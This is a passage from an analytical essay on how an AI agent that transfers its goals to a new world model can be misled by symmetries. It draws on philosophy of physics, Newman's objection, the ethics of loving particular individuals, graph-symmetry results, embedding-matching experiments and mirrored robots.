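### Symmetry as a sign of surplus structure

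The case for making the change permanent comes from the philosophy of physics. Newton's mechanics gives every body an absolute velocity through space. Adding the same velocity to every body in the universe leaves all relative motions unchanged, so no measurement could detect the difference. Ehrenfels (2025) explains in *The Epistemology of Equivalence* that philosophers often take such a symmetry as a sign that the theory describes more than exists.

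Ehrenfels quotes two theses from David Wallace. The first is that if one of several symmetry-related models represents a system successfully, so do the others. The second is that a symmetry that goes beyond those of the mathematics used to define the models indicates redundant structure, which physicists can remove without loss.

On the grid, the argument is that nothing the agent does or observes could reveal which corner is "north-east". The name is then surplus, like absolute velocity, and a utility function that depends on it depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. Averaging removes this dependence and keeps everything that was about the world, such as the preference for corners over other cells.

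Ehrenfels defends a more cautious position, a moderate form of what philosophers call motivationalism. A symmetry gives physicists a reason to look for a theory without the suspect quantity, but in general they shouldn't treat the symmetry-related models as equivalent until they have found one. Finding a theory without absolute velocity took centuries. Leibniz argued that only relative distances were real, but he and his followers could not build a theory on that basis that matched Newton's predictions. The solution was a spacetime geometry in which bodies have relative velocities but no absolute ones.

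For the grid, merging each orbit into one state immediately gives a reduced model. But in that model, an agent that walks from one corner to another ends in the state where it began, even though most people would say it is now somewhere else.

This suggests the analogy with velocity is imperfect. The physicist compares whole histories of the universe, with everything in them changed together. If someone reflected the entire grid, along with the agent, the designer and whatever made one corner special, it would be plausible to say that nothing had really changed. That reasoning does not cover sending the agent to a different corner while everything else stays put. Wallace's second thesis also excludes symmetries that are already automorphisms of the mathematical structure, and the grid's symmetries are automorphisms of its transition structure.

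Ehrenfels also restricts the inference to symmetries that preserve everything observable. An agent's table of transitions may be symmetric only because it leaves something out. For example, the designer may have valued the north-east corner because visitors come in through a door there, and a model of the agent's movements would not include the door.

### Newman's ring of acquaintances

Newman's objection to structuralism bears on both sides of this dispute. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) replied to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the external world. One of Newman's examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and the other two pairs are strangers. A map of this society has four dots on a circle, with a line between neighbours. The map has the same eight symmetries as the corners of the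 grid, so even someone who knows that the lines mean acquaintance can't tell which dot is A.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On one, Russell's view leaves us knowing only how many things there are. On the other, it leaves us knowing how things are related but not which things they are. The second reading fits an agent that has matched two symmetric models. The agent knows a great deal about the new grid, including which cells are corners, but not which corner the old goal referred to.

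Philosophers disagree about how much of a loss this is. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) argues that structural knowledge may be the most we can hope for, and that the idea of uniquely picking out physical relations, or the things they relate, "is based on a myth". If so, an agent that gives up on the north-east corner loses nothing it had. But Votsis also reports that Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter and no longer claimed that we know only structure.

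Russell's concession seems to fit the case of a corner better than the claim Votsis defends, which is about the unobservable causes of what we perceive. A designer can usually walk to a corner and point at it, although pointing is an anchor and goes beyond structure.

### Attachments to particular things

The most serious objection to averaging is that people value particular things, not only kinds of things. Suppose a robot looks after a woman named Ana, whose identical twin Bea lives in the same house. In the robot's model the twins behave exactly the same way, so swapping them is a symmetry. The goal is that Ana has had her medicine.

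| Who has had the medicine | Old utility | Average over the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Ana only | 1 | ½ |
| Bea only | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the robot has one dose, the averaged utilities make it indifferent between the twins. Ana's husband would not be.

Much of the philosophical literature on love is about this kind of attachment. Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, says that lovers see the people they love as irreplaceable, not as bearers of good qualities that someone else might also have. The same seems to be true of pets. Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, describes a $2.3 million project to clone a dog named Missy. Her owners hoped for as close to an exact duplicate as possible, but accepted that the clone would not be Missy.

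A defender of averaging could answer that these attachments are hard to justify. *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability* (Díez and Iacona, 2021) describes a puzzle about love. Lovers think that a person's qualities are reasons for loving that person, yet they regard the person as irreplaceable, even though a perfect duplicate would provide the same reasons. The designer of the grid might likewise be unable to say what is better about the north-east corner. That is an argument for the designer to change their mind, but it doesn't entitle the agent to act as if they already had.

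Another answer is that twins and clones are never really symmetric, because they have different pasts. In a separate essay, *Love and History*, Grau argues that love has a historical dimension, which helps explain why the beloved is irreplaceable. Missy had lived with her family for years, and the clone had not. A model that recorded those years would have no symmetry between the two dogs, so there would be nothing to average.

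This is right, but a model built for prediction may well leave out history. A Markov model can omit past events that no longer affect what happens next without making any prediction worse. Values that depend on history are therefore especially easy to lose when an agent matches models by their dynamics.

The two sides disagree about whether a difference can matter if it doesn't affect the dynamics. Philosophers have a related dispute about haecceitism, the view that two possibilities can differ only in which individual is which. Some motivationalists reject haecceitism, which lets them treat models that differ only in this way as describing the same reality. Ehrenfels doesn't reject it, so even philosophers who are suspicious of surplus structure disagree about whether to reject haecceitism.

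Ana's husband doesn't need haecceitism to justify his preference. He is married to Ana and not to Bea, an ordinary fact that the robot's model omits. The averaged utilities accurately describe the robot's ignorance of that fact, and the robot can reasonably act on them if it can't find out more. But adopting them as its new values would make the robot indifferent to which twin gets the dose, when it merely doesn't know which one matters.

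## How common the ambiguity is in realistic models

How much these disagreements matter depends on how often realistic models have nontrivial symmetries. If a model has only the trivial symmetry, the dynamics allow at most one exact one-to-one map, and the agent doesn't need an anchor or an average. Corridors and empty grids are small and regular, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

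### Large random graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them. If we ignore directions, probabilities and the names of moves, a transition structure is a graph whose vertices are states. In 1963 Erdös and Rényi proved in *Asymmetric Graphs* that almost all large finite graphs have no symmetry. More precisely, if a coin toss decides whether each possible link exists, the probability that the graph has any symmetry falls to zero as the number of vertices grows. But every graph with two to five vertices is symmetric, so toy examples make symmetry look more common than it would be in large models.

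They also measured how far a graph is from being symmetric by counting the links one must add or remove to create a symmetry. Any two vertices can be made interchangeable by removing every link that joins a third vertex to only one of them, because the two then have the same neighbours. The average number of removals over all pairs is at most about half the number of vertices, so at least one pair needs no more than that. Erdös and Rényi then proved that a large random graph usually needs nearly that many changes.

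For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the limit is 499 changes among 499,500 possible links, or 0.1%. Changes this few remove the asymmetry only if they fall on the right links. Suppose an agent's model is wrong about a random 1% of the possible links. Two given states have 1,996 possible links to the other states, so about 20 of these would be wrong. In a typical random graph, about 500 of the other states are linked to just one of the two, so the agent could still tell them apart easily.

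This helps matching by dynamics if realistic models resemble random graphs. They may not, because the world is full of copies, such as identical lamps, standard rooms, and left and right hands. The theorem also fails for infinite graphs. Erdös and Rényi showed that a random graph with countably infinitely many vertices is symmetric with probability 1.

### Matching embeddings without pairs

Experiments on *embeddings* provide more direct evidence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or an image, so that similar items get similar lists. Two networks usually assign quite different numbers to the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated the embeddings of one network into those of another without being told which embeddings came from the same text.

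Jha and colleagues trained their system, vec2vec, on each network's embeddings of a million passages, with no passage in both sets. It combines CycleGAN's discriminators and round-trip penalty with a penalty for changing how similar any two items are. To test vec2vec, they embedded new texts with both networks and checked whether each translated embedding was closest to the other network's embedding of the same text.

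| Test | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia material, with one network also trained on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The ranges cover pairs of networks built on different base models. When both networks had the same kind of base model, comparing their embeddings without any translation already matched at least 99% of the Wikipedia texts, so we can learn little about matching from those pairs.

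The results on familiar text suggest that a large collection of embeddings is irregular enough to have one clearly best match. But the method depended heavily on its setup. For one pair of networks it matched 91% of texts correctly, and this fell to zero when the researchers removed either the round-trip penalty or the similarity penalty. It also needed a lot of data. With a million embeddings from one network and 50,000 from the other, it matched 81% of texts, but with only 10,000 from the other it matched 1%.

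Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which matched almost no texts correctly between networks with different base models, even though both sides contained the same texts. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, found that the search can cause such failures, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the distances were ambiguous.

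Schnaus and colleagues matched images with words. For each of ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision network's embeddings of many pictures and, separately, a language network's embeddings of several descriptions. They looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances between classes, since a cat should be closer to a dog than to an aeroplane in both networks. With only ten classes, they could check all 3.6 million pairings. Most of the networks did better than the 10% accuracy expected by chance, and the best vision network reached 80% on one set of images and 100% on another.

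In a comparison of search methods on a ten-class problem, the pairing with the lowest objective value was always correct. A standard Gromov-Wasserstein solver never found it and matched only 33.5% of the classes correctly. Its answers had an average objective value of 1.31, compared with 0.32 for the correct pairing, so the distances did distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones.

For the larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues chose sets of classes whose distances agreed best between the two networks, and choosing them required knowing the true pairs. Matching accuracy was often high for sets of fewer than 40 classes but fell for larger ones. When they sorted unlabelled images into ten groups and matched the groups to words, the best accuracy was 51.1%. They also warn that symmetry can produce several equally good matches, and that abstract concepts such as freedom of speech may have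 no counterpart among images.

Both studies match items by how similar they are to one another, not by how one state leads to another. The networks also learned from human writing and photographs, which reflect many of the same human interests. An agent's transition structure might be just as irregular, but these experiments don't test that. The medical records also suggest that a map can work well on data like its training data but badly elsewhere, which is a problem if an agent's goals concern states it has rarely or never visited.

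### Repeated parts in real networks

Networks in nature and engineering are much more symmetric than random graphs. MacArthur, Sánchez-García and Anderson counted the symmetries of several real networks in *On Automorphism Groups of Networks* (2007), ignoring the directions and strengths of links. The US power grid, with 4,941 nodes, had about 5 × 10¹⁵² symmetries. A network of gene interactions in fruit flies, with 7,371 nodes, had about 3 × 10⁴⁹³.

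One proposed explanation for this symmetry is the way networks grow. A network that gains one node at a time tends to develop tree-like branches, and swapping identical branches at the same fork leaves the network's structure unchanged. A simple example is two power stations that each connect only to the same third station.

Larger surveys also found that symmetry is common. In *The Impact of Graph Symmetry on Clustering*, Ball and Geyer-Schulz report that more than 70% of 1,699 graphs in a public collection were symmetric. In an earlier study of 902 graphs, they found 272 without symmetry, many of them artificial graphs generated for benchmarks.

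The number of symmetries is a misleading measure of the danger to an agent's values, though. Ten separate pairs of interchangeable nodes give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, symmetries, but none of them affects a goal about a node outside those pairs. Sánchez García (2018) examined 13 networks in *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* and found that most symmetries only rearrange small groups of nodes around a core that no symmetry moves.

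We can estimate the risk from his figures. Suppose an agent travels along the links of a network, its moves have no names, and its designer values one node chosen at random. As with the grid, the chance that a randomly chosen exact map places that node correctly is the number of orbits divided by the number of nodes.

| Network | Nodes | Share that some symmetry moves | Chance of placing the prize correctly |
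|---|---|---|---|
| Roads in California | 1,957,027 | 4.0% | 98% |
| US power grid | 4,941 | 16.7% | 90% |
| Internet providers and other large networks | 34,761 | 54.3% | 55% |
| Human diseases | 1,419 | 71.0% | 48% |

So the power grid's enormous number of symmetries reduces the agent's chance of being right only to 90%, while in the disease network the agent would be wrong slightly more often than right. These are averages, and the chance depends on what the goal concerns. An agent whose goal concerns the core is always right, but one whose goal concerns one of ten identical end stations is right only a tenth of the time.

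These are networks of places or things, but an agent's state may describe the condition of a whole network, and the network's symmetry carries over to such states. *Dimension-reduction of dynamics on real-world networks with symmetry* (Ward, 2021) derives formulas for how far symmetries allow researchers to merge states in models of epidemics and voting. Suppose two patients have contact only with the same nurse, and a disease spreads equally easily to both. A state in which only the first patient is ill then has the same future as one in which only the second is ill, except that the patients are swapped. Someone who cares about a particular patient faces the same problem as Ana's husband.

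### Robots with mirrored limbs

Robots are often symmetric by design, and roboticists take advantage of this. In *Morphologically Symmetric Reinforcement Learning for Ambidextrous Bimanual Manipulation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a robot with two mirrored arms to do tasks such as beating eggs. If the left arm holds the bowl and the right arm the beater, the arms swap roles in the mirrored scene. The dynamics are the same in both scenes, so training one arm also trains the other. The method worked on six simulated tasks and a setup with four arms, and a real robot performed two of the tasks. A robot that matched two such models by their dynamics alone couldn't determine which arm its designer wanted to hold the bowl.

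The four-legged robot in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, by Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), has four symmetries: leaving everything in place, swapping left with right, swapping front with back, and doing both swaps. Cathomen and colleagues note that the transition model alone determines how to mirror the robot's states and actions. This is convenient for transferring policies, but a robot with the goal of lifting its front left leg could end up lifting any of its four legs. If it chose one of the exact maps at random, it would lift each leg with probability ¼.

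The relevant symmetry is harder to describe when a robot relies on camera images. Turning a drawer on a table changes its picture in a complicated way, as well as the direction in which the robot should pull. In *MIRROR*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to transform pictures and commands together. Each recorded step consists of a picture, a command, the next picture and a reward. A discriminator classifies steps as transformed or original, while other penalties make successive transformations combine like rotations. Changing nothing would satisfy all of these requirements, so the researchers also penalised that solution.

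The researchers trained on 100,000 steps for each of four simulated tasks. Using the learned transformations in imitation learning raised the average success rate from 80.48% to 85.12%. On the cube-dropping task, the success rate rose by 9.66 percentage points. When they removed the discriminator, the mismatch between transformed and original steps rose from 0.157 to 1.701, so the recordings helped determine the transformations.

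For value transfer, this is direct evidence that a robot's recordings can stay nearly the same when what it sees and does is substantially relabelled. It doesn't show how common such symmetries are, because Liu and colleagues specified the group of rotations in advance and chose tasks that suited it. The rewards also had to stay the same, a condition that can't be imposed in value transfer.

### A corridor whose ends slip differently

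No real robot is exactly symmetric. For example, one motor is slightly weaker than its counterpart, or a cable pulls to one side. *Complex Networks and Symmetry I* (2010) suggests that real networks need a statistical notion of symmetry because they are imperfect. *Approximate Network Symmetry* (2020) explains that the usual exact measures treat a nearly symmetric network as having no symmetry.

A small asymmetry is enough to make the exact map unique, but the agent has to detect it. Suppose the four-cell corridor has no end sensor and its moves are unlabeled. When the agent tries to step away from the wall, it stays put with probability 0.10 at the left end and 0.11 at the right. Everything else is symmetric, so only this difference rules out the reflected map.

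If the agent makes n attempts at each end, the standard error of the difference between the two observed slip rates is

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89)/n] = √(0.1879/n).

By a common convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the ends were really the same, chance would produce a difference that large only about 5% of the time. For the true difference of 0.01 to equal 1.96 standard errors, we need

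n = 1.96² × 0.1879 / 0.01² ≈ 7,218.

The agent therefore needs about 7,200 attempts at each end. With fewer, chance strongly affects which map fits better. The better-fitting map pairs the end that slips more often in one model with the end that slips more often in the other. If the old model has the exact slip rates, the match is wrong whenever the new estimates are in the wrong order. If both models use estimates from n attempts, the match is wrong when the order is wrong in exactly one of them.

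| Attempts at each end | Chance of the reflected map, old model exact | Chance of the reflected map, both models estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 36% |
| 7,200 | 2.5% | 5% |

The number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the slip rates. If the rates were 0.10 and 0.101, the agent would need about 695,000 attempts at each end.

A richer model can require far fewer attempts at each place because small differences add up. Suppose a building has 100 pairs of mirrored places, and each pair differs in the same way as the corridor's two ends. Reflecting the building swaps all 100 pairs at once, so every pair provides evidence about the reflection. The agent then needs only about 72 attempts at each place. This may partly explain why matching embeddings worked so well with enough texts.

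The differences don't add up when a symmetry swaps only small parts of the model. If two dead-end streets are almost identical, the agent can tell them apart only by the small difference between them, however much it knows about the rest of the city. Most of the symmetries Sánchez García found are local in this way. So it seems likely that an agent with a rich model can usually tell one end of the world from the other, but will be unsure about many pairs of similar things.

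### When model error outweighs the asymmetry

More data removes chance errors but not errors in the models. An ontological crisis happens because the old model was wrong about something, possibly the very difference that was supposed to determine the map.

Suppose the old agent's motion sensor missed some slips, more of them at the left end. The old model has slip rates of 0.10 on the left and 0.11 on the right, but the new model, with a better sensor, has the true rates of 0.13 and 0.12. The sum of squared errors under each map is:

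- true map: (0.13 − 0.10)² + (0.12 − 0.11)² = 0.0010
- reflected map: (0.13 − 0.11)² + (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0008

The reflected map fits better, and further data would only make the agent more confident in it.

The errors can be much larger than the asymmetry, as De Blanc's own example shows. His best match scored about 6.9, and swapping slip rates of 0.10 and 0.11 would add only about 0.002 to such a score. The rest of the misfit doesn't affect the choice between a map and its mirror image if it is the same for both. But if it were lower for the mirror image by as little as 0.03% of the total, it would cancel the evidence from the slips.

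### Rerunning the match

When the agent knows exactly which transitions are possible, it can search for symmetries. Sánchez García found the symmetries of a network of more than five million nodes in about eight seconds on a desktop computer. The agent could then check whether its old utility function is constant on orbits. But probabilities estimated from experience are almost never exactly equal, so an exact search would find nearly every learned model asymmetric.

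A more practical test is to run the matching method many times from different starting points and compare the utilities it transfers. The agent keeps every map that scores as well as the best one, allowing for noise, and computes U∘φ for each. For each new state, it reports the highest and lowest utility and how many runs gave each value. In the corridor, 20 runs might give the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) eleven times and (1, 0, 0, 0) nine times. The agent would report that the utility of each end cell ranges from 0 to 1 and that the middle cells always get 0. A person who saw this would know to ask about one of the ends.

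Comparing the values is better than comparing the maps, because different maps can transfer the same values, as they did for the prized corner of the square grid.

The agent should discard failed runs. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec from 15 starting points on each of two pairs of networks. For the related pair, 14 runs reached 80% accuracy, but for the unrelated pair only 3 did. They measured accuracy against the true matches, which an agent would not know. It would have to rely on the matching score, which was clearly worse for wrong answers in the ten-class image problem. If the remaining maps have equally good scores and still transfer different values, the disagreement is much more likely to come from ambiguity. This happened in the experiment where a simulated walker learned to run forward or backward depending on the random seed.

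Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. If two maps are equally easy to find, ten runs will all return the same one only about 0.2% of the time. But if each run has just a 5% chance of returning the second map, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time, and the agent would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The runs may also share a bias. If each one starts with the same pairing of joints, or uses a network design that favours leaving images unchanged, they may all return the same map even though another fits equally well. Starting some runs from a mirrored map would help reveal this. With heavily smoothed Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, every run can return the same mixture of the two maps, so the transferred values have no spread.

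All the runs normally use the same recordings, too. With 1,000 attempts at each end of the slippery corridor, the reflected map may fit slightly better by chance, and a search that always finds the best fit will then return it every time. Allowing for noise in the scores would keep the true map in the comparison, but only if some run had found it. The agent can also resample its recordings, drawing steps at random with replacement, and repeat the match on each new sample. If the other map often fits the new samples better, the evidence is too weak to choose between the two. Resampling would not reveal the faulty motion sensor, though, because its errors are in the old model and would make the reflected map fit better on every sample.
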